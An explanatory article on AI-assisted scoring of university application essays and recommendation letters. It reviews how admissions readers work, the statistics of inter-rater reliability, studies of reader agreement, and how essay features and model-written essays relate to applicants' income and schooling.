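# AI-assisted grading of university applications: reliability, fairness and the use of essays and recommendation letters

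## How applications are read and how a machine can score them

AI-assisted grading of university applications means using software to score parts of an application, most often the essays and sometimes the recommendation letters. Admissions offices call the people who do this scoring readers, and a model that does the same job is an AI reader. The practice is still rare. *Policy and Practice in U.S. College Admissions* (Bloem, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a July 2025 College Board survey in which 1% of American colleges said they used automated scoring for written materials and another 16% were considering it. The 1% is a rough figure because only 345 officials answered, though the survey went to about 2,800 institutions. Virginia Tech has since started using an AI reader for its application essays, and in September 2026 the House Committee on Education and Workforce asked the Government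 Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, to find out how common such uses are.

Demand for machine scoring comes from the number of applications that universities have to read. Hughes, Correa and colleagues (2026), in *End-of-season report, 2025–2026*, counted 10,786,782 first-year applications through the Common App, the shared online form that 1,146 institutions used that season. They came from 1,527,328 applicants, an average of 7.06 each. Since 2016–17, the number of applicants has risen 70% and the number of applications 154%. Part of that growth comes from colleges joining the platform, but students also apply to more places than they used to.

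Readers have little time for each application. *Making a Pecan Pie* (Talkad Sukumar, Metoyer and He, 2018) studied a highly selective private university where each reader got through 1,000 to 2,000 applications in roughly four months, or something like 12 to 24 every working day. A traditional full reading takes 15 to 30 minutes, according to *Innovative Practices of Interest*, a set of College Board case studies from 2016, so the heaviest loads would take six to twelve hours a day. Committees can move much faster. In the session that opens GBH's *What the people who read your college application really think* (2016), the admissions committee at the College of the Holy Cross in Massachusetts spent about two minutes on each of 23 applications.

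Most universities are not under this kind of pressure because they accept most applicants. In *College Admissions*, Klasik (2025) puts 21% of American colleges in the three most competitive categories of Barron's, a widely used selectivity ranking. But large public universities are also under pressure. The University of California, San Diego had 130,835 first-year applicants for fall 2023, and its admissions staff grows from 50 to nearly 300 each season to handle the workload.

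### What is in a file

A typical application includes a transcript of courses and grades, perhaps test scores, a list of activities, one or more essays, and letters of recommendation from teachers or a school counsellor. British universities ask for a personal statement and a reference. American graduate programmes ask for a statement of purpose and usually three letters.

Colleges differ in how much application material they ask for. In the survey that Bloem and colleagues report, 97% required a transcript, 44% required an essay and 36% required letters, while 71% made the SAT or ACT optional. Selective colleges ask for essays and letters much more often. Among those admitting fewer than 40% of applicants, 95% required or recommended essays and 88% required or recommended letters.

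The important distinction for machine scoring is between numbers and prose. Grades and test scores are numbers, so a university can combine them with a formula, without a reader. Essays and recommendation letters have to be judged by someone before they can count. Judging them is the slow step, which AI readers are now meant to take over.

Readers consider the parts of an application in relation to one another. Those whom Talkad Sukumar and colleagues watched usually began with demographic and family details, then read the academic record, the letters and the activities, and left the essays until near the end, though they also moved back and forth. A reader who follows this order knows where the applicant went to school and what the parents do for a living before she reaches the essay. An AI reader that receives only the essay is doing a different task, even if its score is recorded in the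 same place.

### From reading to decision

Most American colleges use holistic review for at least some applicants, which means they judge the whole application in context, without fixed weights for grades, tests, essays or letters. The main alternatives are a formula set by the college and guaranteed admission for anyone who meets criteria set by the state.

Admissions officers use the word "holistic" for several practices. In *What Are We Talking About When We Talk About Holistic Review?*, Bastedo, Bowman and colleagues (2018) asked 311 officers at selective colleges what they meant by it. About half described reading the whole file, with every document considered and no single one deciding the outcome. About 30% meant the whole context, judging achievements against what the applicant's school and family could offer. About a fifth meant the whole person, including character and what the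 applicant would bring to campus. Eight officers at one large public university split evenly between whole file and whole context. Anyone who wants a model to "read holistically" therefore has to specify which meaning they intend.

History gives some reason to be careful with subjective judgements of applicants, because the same discretion has served nearly opposite purposes. In the decades before the Second World War, Harvard, Yale and Princeton began to weigh "character" and "personality" because they wanted fewer Jewish students, many of whom had strong academic records. Later advocates defended individual reading as a way to recognise students who had done well in poor circumstances.

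In 2016 the University of Washington used a mechanical rule to turn readers' judgements into admission decisions. Two officers each judged a file holistically and gave it an overall score from 1 to 9. The office added the two scores and admitted applicants in groups, starting with the highest total. Scores for academic strength and personal qualities helped to separate applicants within a group.

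At the University of Pennsylvania, in the same set of case studies, two officers read a file together, one usually taking the academic material and the other the essays and activities. They talked it through in five to eight minutes and agreed on a recommendation. The file then went to a selection committee, though doubtful and weak cases went to another officer first.

These designs handle disagreement differently. When two readers' scores are added, a 9 and a 3 give the same total as two 6s, so the total doesn't show that the readers disagreed about the first applicant. Readers who discuss an application together can find out why they differ, perhaps because one of them missed a line in a letter. But they produce one joint recommendation instead of two independent scores, so nobody can later work out how often they would have agreed on their own. Pennsylvania also paired junior with senior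 staff, which is good for training, but some of their agreement may be deference.

Many offices add a discrepancy rule, which sends a file to another reader when two scores differ by more than a set amount. The University of California has such a rule. Its campuses consider up to 13 factors with no set weights, and those that use holistic review give each application a single score, which the *Annual Report on Undergraduate Admissions Requirements and Comprehensive Review* (University of California Academic Senate, 2026) calls a "read score". Berkeley assigns two readers to each file. New readers at Davis score about a hundred sample applications before they read real ones, and the office slips test files into their queue during the season to check whether their standards have changed. The university says that it uses no AI in the process. Still, an AI reader would fit easily into a routine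 of separate scores, test files and a discrepancy rule, because the software would only have to supply one of the scores, whereas it would have no such obvious place in a process based on discussion.

### Three ways to build an AI reader

AI readers differ mainly in what supplies their standard of a good application.

A decision-trained model takes its standard from past admissions decisions. Waters and Miikkulainen (2013), in *GRADE*, describe one that they built for PhD admissions in computer science at the University of Texas at Austin. The system turned each file into a list of 427 numbers. Grades and test scores became percentile bands. For the recommendation letters, the software counted the words and compressed the counts into 50 numbers. The developers then fitted a logistic regression to 1,467 past applications, which means finding a set of weights *w* such that

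p(admit) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·x))

comes as close as possible to what the committee really did, where *x* is the applicant's list of numbers. GRADE finally converted the probability into a score between 0 and 5, the scale that the human readers used.

One of those inputs shows how such a model inherits a committee's past decisions. Applicants had attended 714 different institutions, too many to handle one by one, so GRADE replaced each institution's name with the historical log odds of admission for its applicants. For colleges with few past applicants, the system pulled the figure towards a common starting value. If the committee had admitted 25 of 50 applicants from one college, the log odds were about 0. If it had admitted 5 of 50 from another, they were about −2.2, which put the next applicant from that college at a disadvantage. The figure is the same whether the committee had good reasons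 for those 45 rejections or had never heard of the college.

Past decisions are also difficult to use as training data because a rejection is often weak evidence about the applicant. The Texas committee adjusted its choices to the number of new students the faculty wanted in each research area. At San Diego, about 12,500 people recently applied for 300 places in computer science. Most rejections in a pool like that happen because there is no room, but the model is trained on them as examples of weak applications. Because rejected applicants go elsewhere, the university also can't tell from its own records which of them would have done well.

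A rating-trained model learns from scores that human readers gave to essays or letters. A university might ask trained readers to score 5,000 old essays for leadership using a rubric, a written scale that defines each score, and then fit a model to predict those scores from the text. Because the readers judged only the essays, their scores don't depend on the university's places or budget, but they do reflect the readers' taste. Each score can be treated as a combination of the quality the rubric describes, a preference the readers share, and noise particular to that reader on that day. With enough essays, the noise largely averages out, but the model still learns the shared preference. If nearly all the readers like a certain kind of polished anecdote, the model will reward it more consistently than any of them did.

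The third kind, the prompted model, is a general language model that takes a rubric and an essay and returns a score, without any retraining. It needs no archive of old files, and an office can have one running in an afternoon. Its scoring depends on the huge body of text it was trained on and the developer's later tuning, so it inherits whatever associations that material holds between style, background and merit. The rubric's vagueness also carries over into the scores. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Admissions Committees Best Practices* advises graduate committees to discuss common terms before they start, since reviewers come with different experiences of them. Reviewers can discuss what "resilience" means, but a model will apply some meaning to the word, and the office may not know which. Small changes in the prompt's wording or a new version of the model can also change the scores.

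These methods can overlap. An office that includes ten scored essays in the prompt passes on some of its readers' habits to the model. A university can also take an essay score from a model trained on ratings and feed it into a model of the whole file trained on admissions decisions, but the result is then subject to both kinds of error.

### Reliability and validity

Inter-rater reliability is the extent to which independent readers give the same application the same score, or at least rank applicants similarly. Validity is whether a score measures what it is meant to measure and supports the use the university makes of it. For example, an essay score might be a fair measure of writing skill but still be a poor reason to reject a physics applicant.

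Software can easily score more reliably than human readers, but reliable scores can still measure the wrong thing. A program that scores essays by counting their words gives an essay the same score on every run and at every university, but it measures only length. Any AI reader can make this kind of error in a less visible way. Its consistency then makes the error worse in one respect, because it repeats the error on every file in the pool, whereas two human readers with different blind spots will sometimes disagree and send the file to a third.

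Reliability still matters, because noise limits how valid a score can be. In classical test theory, the standard mathematics of measurement error, the correlation between a score and any outcome cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. An essay score with a reliability of 0.49 could therefore correlate at most 0.7 with graduation, even if the essays themselves contained perfect information. A more consistent reader raises this limit, but finding out how close the scores come to it requires comparing them with outcomes.

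### Proxies and subgroup gaps

A proxy is a feature that lets a model infer an applicant's income, race or sex even when the data doesn't state them. School names and postcodes are familiar examples, but essays contain many others, such as vocabulary, the sports an applicant plays, or a summer abroad.

This is why deleting a column from the data may not remove a bias. Suppose a committee has marked women down for years, and a university trains a model on its decisions after removing the applicants' sex. The model is still trained to reproduce those decisions. If women's files mention softball or a girls' school more often than men's, these words help predict rejection, so they get negative weights and the model still marks women down. A model that includes sex but gives it a weight of zero may have the same bias, because the column adds nothing once these proxies have supplied the same information.

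A university also cannot simply remove every proxy, because whole-context review depends on knowing that an applicant's school offered few advanced courses. That fact is closely tied to socioeconomic status (SES), which admissions data often record only by whether the college waived the application fee. The same school name can lead a reader to give credit for difficult circumstances or cause a model to give lower scores to every applicant from that school. The university has to examine the scores to find out whether the information raises or lowers them, which is what matters.

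The first check is usually the subgroup gap, the difference in average score between two groups of applicants, normally measured in standard deviations. If fee-waiver applicants average 6.0 on a nine-point scale, other applicants average 6.5 and the standard deviation is 1.25, the gap is 0.4. A gap of this size matters at selective universities because they choose from the top of the range, where small differences in averages have large effects. If both groups' scores follow a bell curve with the same spread, a cut-off that admits 10% of the higher-scoring group will admit fewer than 5% of the lower-scoring one. The gap alone cannot show whether the scorer is biased, because the groups may really differ in what the score measures, and a bias that cancels out a real difference would leave no gap.

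### Putting a number on agreement

The simplest measure of reliability is the percentage of files on which two readers agree. It flatters them, because two people who scored at random would also agree some of the time. Kappa corrects for this. Take two readers who each pass or fail the same 100 essays:

| | Reader B passes | Reader B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reader A passes** | 40 | 15 | 55 |
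| **Reader A fails** | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| **Total** | 55 | 45 | 100 |

They agree on 40 passes and 30 fails, so raw agreement is 70%. Each passes 55% of the essays. If they did so without reading a word, both would pass an essay 0.55 × 0.55 = 30.25% of the time and both would fail it 0.45 × 0.45 = 20.25% of the time, which makes 50.5% agreement by chance. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

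κ = (0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) ≈ 0.39

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Kappa can be much lower than raw agreement when nearly everybody passes. If the two readers had both passed 70 essays, both failed none and disagreed on the other 30 in the same way as before, raw agreement would still be 70%, but chance agreement would be 74.5% and kappa would fall slightly below zero. An agreement rate from a university or a software vendor therefore means little without the distribution of scores.

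Most admissions scales have more than two points, and scores of 6 and 7 for the same application are a much smaller disagreement than scores of 2 and 9. Weighted kappa counts larger disagreements more heavily. In its common quadratic form, a two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference.

The intraclass correlation, another common measure, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applicants rather than from differences between readers and noise. Some versions ignore a constant difference in severity, so a reader who always scores one point below a colleague counts as perfectly consistent with her. This is harmless if both of them score every file, but if the office divides applicants by region, everyone in the stricter reader's region gets a score one point lower than the colleague would have given.

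## How far human readers agree with one another

Most of the evidence on agreement between readers comes from medical schools and residency programmes (hospital posts in which new doctors specialise), which have often had several people score the same applicant. There is much less evidence on undergraduate and doctoral admissions. For undergraduates, *Using personal statements in college admissions* (2022) is useful because its sample is large and includes rejected applicants.

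The researchers removed the names from 806 personal statements of about 250 words, written by applicants to a psychology degree at a Dutch university. Two readers gave each statement a single mark from 1 to 5 for how suitable the applicant seemed. A different pair scored it on a five-part rubric that included motivation and writing skill. The intraclass correlation for a single reader was 0.32 for the overall marks and 0.50 for the rubric scores.

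Some of that improvement probably comes from combining five judgements into the rubric score, which cancels some of the noise whatever the judgements are about. For writing skill alone, the figure was only 0.39. The students' later records showed that the extra consistency didn't improve predictions of first-year grades or dropping out. Both kinds of score correlated at 0.09 with grades and at about zero with dropping out.

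### What a second reader adds

If readers are equally good and make independent errors, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of *k* readers from *r*, the correlation between two single readers:

reliability of the average = *k r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r*)

If the scores of two single readers correlate at *r* = 0.5, averaging them raises reliability to 1 / 1.5, or 0.67. Reaching 0.8 takes four readers, and reaching 0.9 takes nine. If the correlation is only 0.32, as with the overall marks in the Dutch sample, reaching 0.8 takes nine readers.

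When a university admits few applicants, who gets in can depend heavily on who reads the applications, even if readers' scores correlate at 0.5. Suppose that 1,000 people apply for 100 places, that readers' scores alone decide admission, and that the scores are bivariate normal, meaning roughly that each reader's scores follow a bell curve and the two sets are linearly related. Two readers who correlate at 0.5 and each pick their top 100 will have about 32 applicants in common, compared with 10 if they picked at random. Two independent pairs of readers, each using the pair's average scores, will have about 44 in common. At a correlation of 0.32, two single readers would have only about 23 in common.

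The two readers who chose 32 of the same applicants still agree on 86% of the pool, because both reject most of it, but their kappa is only about 0.25.

If a very large panel of similar readers chose 100 applicants, a single reader would pick about 47 of them, and a pair would pick about 58. Berkeley and other offices that assign two readers to each file gain this kind of improvement. The limited agreement also matters for testing software, because an AI reader that reproduced the panel's view perfectly would still correlate at only about 0.71 with any one panel member.

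Few universities admit people on an essay score alone. When grades also count, all readers use the same grades, so their lists of applicants to admit overlap more.

### Statements and letters

Some residency readers agree much less than the Dutch ones did. In *Re-evaluating the role of personal statements in pediatric residency admissions*, Curry, Kirpalani and colleagues (2025) asked four faculty members from two Canadian programmes to score 60 statements on a 10-point scale already used by one of the programmes. Two people read each statement, and the intraclass correlations for the two pairs were −0.24 and −0.13. A negative value means that a statement's two scores tended to be further apart than unrelated scores would be. With only 30 statements per pair, the safest interpretation is that the readers agreed no more than chance would predict.

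ChatGPT had written half of these statements, and the readers seem to have disagreed partly about that half. In one pair, the first reader gave the ChatGPT statements an average of 7.0 and the human ones 5.9, while the second reader's averages were 4.9 and 7.1. The readers in the other pair also favored opposite groups, but by smaller margins. The readers had no structured training in using the scale, which probably increased their disagreement.

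A study of recommendation letters shows more clearly which judgements people can make consistently. Saudek, Treat and colleagues (2020), in *A novel faculty development tool for writing a letter of recommendation*, scored 30 letters sent to an American paediatric residency programme. They gave stock phrases, such as "I give my highest recommendation", between −2 and 2 points. They rated features such as how well the writer described working with the applicant on a 5-point scale, and how well the writer described particular abilities, such as leadership or resilience, on a 3-point scale. Agreement, measured by the single-reader intraclass correlation, was 0.82 for the phrases, 0.60 for the features and 0.28 for the abilities.

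The readers agreed well when finding a phrase but poorly when judging how convincingly a letter described someone's resilience. Finding a phrase is also easier to automate. The team had worked on the rubric together through six rounds of practice letters, so ordinary readers would probably agree less.

An older orthopaedic study by Dirschl found a similar spread. Its intraclass correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.98 across parts of the application, with personal statements and letters among the lowest, according to Curry and colleagues.

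Readers can agree closely even on written material if the scoring form is detailed enough. *The development and psychometric properties of a measure* describes such a form for personal statements and reference letters. The consistency of total scores was above 0.90, but the test used only 15 submissions. Scoring took about 12 minutes per applicant, so a reader with 1,500 applications in a season would need about 300 hours for the written parts alone.

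### Whole files

Readers of a whole application have more information, but they also have to weigh it all up. In *Comparing 2 Approaches for the File Review of Residency Applications* (Gawad and colleagues, 2021), ten surgeons and surgical residents at the University of Ottawa scored the same seven applications, each out of 35. Five used the programme's old form, which asked for an overall rating of each document. The other five used a new form that asked about traits such as teamwork and leadership and gave examples of what would merit each score.

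The average of five readers had a reliability of 0.55 with the old form and 0.82 with the new one. Most other figures in this field are for single readers, and the Spearman–Brown formula, used in reverse, converts these two to single-reader values of about 0.20 and 0.48. The biggest gain was on reference letters, from 0.30 to 0.82 for five readers. But the test used only seven files, and the confidence intervals for the two overall five-reader figures overlap widely (0.19 to 0.88 for the old form and 0.57 to 0.96 for the new one). The new form looks promising, but a programme that wanted to rely on it should repeat the test with more applications.

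### Interviews

Researchers have studied interviews more than any other subjective part of medical selection. Kreiter, O'Shea and colleagues (2018), in *A meta-analytic perspective on the valid use of subjective human judgement*, put the reliability of the traditional interview at about 0.42, based on 33 studies with 2,325 applicants. They included only studies that estimated how consistent scores would be if applicants repeated the whole interview with new interviewers and new questions. This is a stricter test than comparing two interviewers in the same room, who hear the same answers and can therefore agree even if the applicant would have done worse on another day.

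The 0.42 average mostly reflects job interviews, however, because it counts each study equally and 28 of the 33 studies come from one meta-analysis of hiring. The five medical studies, also weighted equally, average 0.31.

*Reliability of Multiple Mini-Interviews and traditional interviews within and between institutions* (Jerant, Henderson and colleagues, 2017) covers a larger medical sample of 4,993 people who interviewed at one or more of five public medical schools in California between 2011 and 2013. At three of the schools, each applicant had two traditional interviews of 30 to 60 minutes. The correlations between the two interviewers' scores at these schools were 0.07, 0.29 and 0.44.

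The remaining two schools used a newer format, multiple mini-interviews, in which applicants go round a circuit of ten-minute stations and nearly always meet one rater at each. The reliability of the total score was 0.68 with ten stations and 0.60 with seven. The totals were this reliable because they combined so many interviews. Working backwards from them gives a reliability of only about 0.18 for a single station at either school, which is lower than that of one traditional interview at two of the three other schools.

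Faculty can be about as inconsistent in judging applicants' communication and professionalism as reviewers are in judging research grants. *Assessing Residency Applicants' Communication and Professionalism* reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.26 for faculty ratings of 125 applicants. Alpha is a measure of agreement related to kappa that can handle missing scores. *Ranking versus rating in peer review of research grant applications* reports 0.25 for reviewers in the second phase of a grant competition.

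The table gives each of the main results as the reliability of one reader or one interview, so that they can be compared. Figures marked with an asterisk come from the Spearman–Brown formula.

| Material | Study | Applicants or documents | One reader or interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal statements, overall mark | *Using personal statements in college admissions* | 806 | 0.32 |
| Personal statements, five-part rubric | *Using personal statements in college admissions* | 806 | 0.50 |
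| Personal statements, 10-point scale | Curry and colleagues | 60 | below 0 |
| Letters: phrases, features, abilities | Saudek and colleagues | 30 | 0.82, 0.60, 0.28 |
| Whole files, rated by document | Gawad and colleagues | 7 | 0.20* |
| Whole files, rated by trait | Gawad and colleagues | 7 | 0.48* |
| Traditional interviews, mostly for jobs | Kreiter and colleagues | 2,325 | 0.42 |
| Traditional interviews, three medical schools | Jerant and colleagues | 4,993 across all five schools | 0.07 to 0.44 |
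| One mini-interview station, two medical schools | Jerant and colleagues | 4,993 across all five schools | 0.18* |

### Where on the scale readers disagree

A single reliability figure covers the whole scale, so it can't show whether readers are surer about some applicants than about others. Stansfield and Kreiter (2007), in *Conditional reliability of admissions interview ratings*, looked at 441 applicants to the University of Iowa's medical school, each rated by two faculty members on a five-point scale. For comparison, they simulated 100,000 applicants whose raters drew scores at random from the same distribution.

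When the first rater's average was above about 4.5 or below about 3.2, the second rater came closer to it than chance would predict. When the first rater's average was between 3.6 and 4.2, the second rater was further from it than chance would predict. Stansfield and Kreiter suspect that many raters gave a 4 when they meant "I don't know".

The result for the extremes is more convincing than the result for the middle. The simulated raters drew each of their scores for an applicant separately, so their averages had half the spread of the real ones. Two such averages will usually be close, which makes the real raters look worse by comparison than they should in the middle of the scale. Still, the Ottawa surgeons showed a similar pattern. Both forms ranked the same applicant first and the same applicant last, and the disagreements were about the five in between.

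Readers are least sure about applicants in the middle of the range. This is a problem for a programme that invites about half of its applicants to interview, because its cut-off falls in that group. A discrepancy rule won't necessarily help. Two readers may both give a 4 because neither has formed a view, and their scores will still count as good agreement.

### Order and fatigue

Readers in these studies often worked in better conditions than admissions staff do in a busy season. The Dutch readers saw the statements in random order and spread the work over several sittings in about five weeks to limit fatigue. This is sensible for measuring the rubric, but the results may overstate agreement among admissions staff reading their twentieth file of the day.

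Jerant and colleagues adjusted the California interview scores for the date in the interview season, the number of interviews the applicant had already done, and the applicant's grades and background. Agreement between schools fell only slightly for traditional interviews, from 0.30 to 0.27, and stayed at 0.47 for mini-interviews. This suggests that the time of year matters little to agreement, but we can't infer from it whether interviewers judge differently late in the afternoon.

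An admissions office could easily test whether readers' scores drift during the day by giving some readers a test file first thing in the morning and others the same file at the end of the day. Davis already slips test files into its readers' queues. Readers should be assigned to the two times at random, because those who work late might otherwise simply be stricter.

### What readers have in front of them

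Two readers can also disagree because they know different things about an applicant. In *Contextualizing the SAT*, Bastedo, Glasener and colleagues (2019) tested how much one extra piece of context changes a judgement. They asked 321 admissions officers at selective American colleges to each read four fictional applications, two from low-SES applicants and two from high-SES applicants, and recommend acceptance, rejection or the waiting list. All the officers could see the parents' education and the high school's graduation rate. A random half also saw the median SAT scores for the applicant's school and neighbourhood.

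At the most selective colleges, for example, one low-SES applicant had scored 670 in critical reading at a school where the median was 430, and a high-SES applicant had scored 720 at a school where it was 600. Bastedo and colleagues expected the medians to help only the low-SES applicants.

The medians helped both groups by similar amounts. The odds that an officer would recommend acceptance were 2.44 times as high with the medians as without them, and each applicant's chance of a recommendation rose by between 5 and 11 percentage points. The results for individual applicants are uncertain, since only two of the four passed the study's lenient threshold for statistical significance (p < 0.10). The overall effect is clearer, and it means that an office can change its readers' decisions by adding a few numbers to the file, though the change may not favour the applicants it meant to help.

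The essays had less influence. One low-SES and one high-SES applicant wrote about overcoming hardship, and seven admissions officers outside the experiment had rated those two essays as showing much more perseverance than the other essays. Yet the officers in the experiment were no more likely to recommend these two applicants.

The rest of the file may also affect how readers score an essay. Officers who had seen the SAT medians scored one high-SES applicant's essay a quarter of a point higher, on a six-point scale, than officers who had not, though the text was the same. This happened with only one of the four essays and may be chance. If the effect is real, essay scores from whole-file readings are a problem as training data for a model, because they partly reflect information that isn't in the essay.

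The experiment's intraclass correlation of 0.76 reflects differences between officers, not agreement among them, because the analysis grouped the recommendations by officer instead of by applicant. The high value means that some officers tended to accept all four applicants while others accepted none. The researchers had matched the applicants' grades and scores to the selectivity of each officer's college, but officers at the least selective of the three tiers were still much more willing to admit. Some of the remaining variation may reflect how strict individual officers are.

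### Formula or committee

Kreiter and colleagues also reviewed 161 comparisons between experts who combined information in their heads and formulas that combined it with fixed weights, and so always gave the same answer for the same information. Most comparisons concerned medical or psychological predictions, and the formulas did somewhat better on average. In six studies of academic selection, with 897 people, the formulas' predictions correlated at 0.58 with later grades and the experts' at 0.48.

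The review concludes that holistic review "is not a valid alternative" to a statistical approach, which is hard to dispute for predicting grades. A committee may still be useful, because many colleges say they also want people who will contribute to campus life, and nobody has included that in the outcome data. A formula can also include human judgement. Readers can score an essay or an interview, and the formula can give that score the same weight for every applicant.

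Kreiter (2013), in *A Proposal for Evaluating the Validity of Holistic-Based Admission Processes*, suggested a way to test the claim that committees notice something valuable that nobody measures. If they do, independent readers should notice it in the same applicants. The test starts with a formula's ranking and records how far each reader moves each applicant up or down. Suppose one reader moves an applicant up 40 places and another, working alone, moves her up 35. If this happens regularly, the readers are responding to something in the files that the formula misses, but if their adjustments are unrelated, the committee is only adding random error.

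High agreement among readers would support the committee's case but not prove it, because readers can share a prejudice. For example, two readers who both favour applicants from schools they know will make many of the same adjustments.

It is safer to remove the part of each reader's scores that the formula can predict, and correlate what remains, than to subtract the formula's score from each reader's score. Subtraction makes the two readers' results correlate because both contain the same formula score. Even two readers who gave completely random scores would show a correlation of 0.5, assuming that all the scores have the same spread.

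The result can be very different from ordinary inter-rater reliability. If two readers' scores correlate at 0.5 with each other and at 0.7 with the formula, the parts of their scores that the formula doesn't predict correlate at only 0.02, so nearly all their agreement comes from information already in the formula. If each reader's scores correlate at 0.5 with the formula instead, those parts correlate at 0.33, which means the readers also agree on something the formula doesn't capture. Kreiter points out that most highly selective medical schools and graduate programmes already have the records needed to calculate this.

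### Perspective or noise

One reply to these low figures is that readers ought to differ. A surgeon and a junior doctor may want different things from a new colleague, and both may be right. Similarly, medical schools agreed less with one another in traditional interviews than in mini-interviews, and Jerant and colleagues suggest that the schools may have been looking for different kinds of student.

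Their data allow a rough check of whether noise explains the disagreement between schools. The correlation between two noisy scores cannot, on average, exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities, even if both measure the same thing. For the second and third of the traditional schools, this limit is about 0.49 and the observed correlation was 0.28, so the schools may also have valued different things. For the first and third, the limit is about 0.28 and the observed correlation was 0.24, so noise could account for nearly all the disagreement.

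One Canadian residency programme provides better evidence of a difference in perspective. Two faculty members and two residents independently read all 103 applications. According to the summary in *Dedicated Poster Abstracts*, reliability was 0.93 between readers at the same level of training and 0.58 between levels. If the disagreement had been noise, readers at the same level should have disagreed just as much. Faculty also gave higher scores, averaging 7.6 out of 10 against the residents' 6.6. With only two people in each group, though, the differences may reflect these four readers' tastes rather than those of faculty and residents in general.

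Readers may disagree because they have different standards or because they score inconsistently. The most direct test is to give them some of the same files again after a few months, when they have forgotten their first scores. If a reader repeats her earlier judgements and still differs from a colleague, they have different standards, which the office can discuss and either accept or correct. If she can't reproduce her own scores, they don't reflect a consistent standard. Most of the studies above compared different readers on a single occasion, so they can't separate these two causes.

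When an applicant gets only one reader, the result depends partly on which reader they happen to get, even if readers differ for good reasons. A programme that values the perspectives of both faculty and residents has to have one of each read every file.

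## What essays reveal about income, schooling and AI help

Human readers agree only loosely on how good an essay is, but essays also contain information that nobody is scoring them for. The largest body of evidence on this comes from *Essay Content is Strongly Related to Household Income and SAT Scores* (Alvero, Giebel and colleagues, 2021), which analysed 238,892 essays by 59,723 applicants to the University of California. The applicants were a random sample from a pool of more than 165,000 who applied in November 2016. Each applicant answered four of eight prompts in up to 350 words each, and the researchers joined the four answers into one document. They had each applicant's SAT score and self-reported household income, but no readers' scores or admission decisions.

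### Turning essays into numbers

The researchers measured the essays in two ways. The first was topic modelling, which groups words that tend to occur in the same documents. "Baseball", "bat" and "glove" would probably form one topic. The software removes punctuation and very common words, reduces the remaining words to their stems, and then describes each essay as a mixture of topics, perhaps 20% baseball and 5% family. Researchers have to choose the number of topics, and standard measures of fit supported using 70. The software did not use income or test scores. The researchers named the topics afterwards based on their most typical words, with labels such as "winning competitions" and "social anxiety".

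The second method was a commercial program called Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), which has a fixed dictionary and counts how often an essay uses words or characters from each of 89 categories, such as verbs, commas, long words and words about family. These categories roughly capture an essay's style, while the topics capture its content.

Some of these features correlated with SAT scores on their own. The correlation was 0.43 for comma use, 0.38 for long words and −0.47 for verbs. Among the topics, it was 0.57 for "seeking answers" and −0.40 for "time management". The word categories showed a similar pattern for income.

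Alvero and colleagues then used all the features together to predict income and SAT scores. They fitted each regression to 90% of the applicants, tested it on the other 10%, and repeated this until every applicant had been in a test group.

| Predictor | Variation in income explained | Variation in SAT scores explained |
|---|---|---|
| 70 topics | 16.1% | 48.6% |
| 89 word categories | 12.9% | 43.6% |
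| SAT total | 11.9% | – |

Because the topics explain 16% of the variation in income, predicted and actual income correlate at 0.40. If both follow bell curves, a program using the topics to guess whether a family's income is above or below the median would be right about 63% of the time. That is a poor guess about one applicant, but many weak proxies that work in the same direction can shift a whole group's average score.

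A language model can use more information from an essay than word counts. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics* (2025), GPT-4o inferred students' gender from their essays with 86–96% accuracy, and whether English was their first language with 75–87% accuracy. These figures exclude essays for which the model answered "uncertain", so they overstate how accurate it would be across all essays.

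Word counts alone reveal less about an applicant's schooling. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy* (2025) used LIWC word categories from admissions essays to predict whether applicants attended a public or private school, whether their parents had been to college, and whether their grades were above the median. It describes the models as "not extremely accurate".

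### Containing a signal and rewarding it

Alvero and colleagues' best-known finding is that essays are more closely related to income than SAT scores are, but this compares two different kinds of measure. The SAT total is a single number that colleges use as it is. The 16% figure for essays comes from the weighting of the 70 topics that best predicts income, and no admissions office scores essays that way.

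The figure is better treated as a ceiling, because any score that adds up these topics with fixed weights can correlate with income at about 0.40 at most. It could also correlate at zero, or favour poorer applicants. If income and scores both follow bell curves, a score at the ceiling would put the richer half of applicants about 0.64 standard deviations above the poorer half. The same calculation gives a gap of about 0.55 for the SAT total. Essay scores could therefore be somewhat worse than the SAT, but the study doesn't show that they are. A university could find out only by measuring the gap between richer and poorer applicants in its own essay scores.

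There is some reason to expect essay scores to differ by income. Most essay features associated with high income are also associated with high SAT scores, so a reader who likes abstract themes and long words will favor applicants with either. A model trained on admissions decisions could learn the same preference, even if the committee that made them never thought about details such as punctuation.

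Essay topics predicted an applicant's SAT total with a typical error of about 125 points, so a model that scores essays could bring back much of the information that colleges meant to drop when they stopped asking for test scores. Income explains only part of this link. When the researchers split applicants into ten income groups, essays still explained about 40% of the variation in SAT scores in the middle groups and 25–30% in the richest, where scores vary less.

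Essays may also hold some information about how well applicants will do in college. *The topography of thought* measured how much ground application essays cover as they move from one idea to another. Students whose essays covered more ground later got slightly better college grades, even in subjects such as engineering and nursing, where grades depend little on essay writing. A university that wants to use this information will have trouble separating it from what essays reveal about class.

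The California figures depend on having a lot of text from a broad pool of applicants. Predictions from a single essay were weaker than those from all four. When Alvero and colleagues applied their method to older data on students enrolled at the University of Texas at Austin, word categories explained only 21% of the variation in SAT scores, less than half the California figure. The Texas data excluded most of the weaker applicants because they had not been admitted. A university that tests its software only on enrolled students will therefore tend to underestimate how much the software can infer about applicants.

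### Essays by language models

All the California essays date from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which changed what an essay can show about its author. *Large language models, social demography, and hegemony* (Alvero, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 150,000 application essays with over 25,000 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote for the same prompts. The models' style varied less from essay to essay than the applicants' did, and was closest to that of applicants with college-educated parents and those from better-off neighbourhoods. The models wrote more like men on the features where men and women differed most, but this often reversed when the researchers looked at several features at once or only at applicants from public schools.

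An applicant could try to correct for this by telling the model who they are. *Poor Alignment and Steerability of Large Language Models* (2025) tested this with essays by 30,000 applicants to a selective university. Eight models answered the same essay questions, once with only the question in the prompt and once with the real applicant's demographic details added, such as sex, race, location and whether their parents had been to college.

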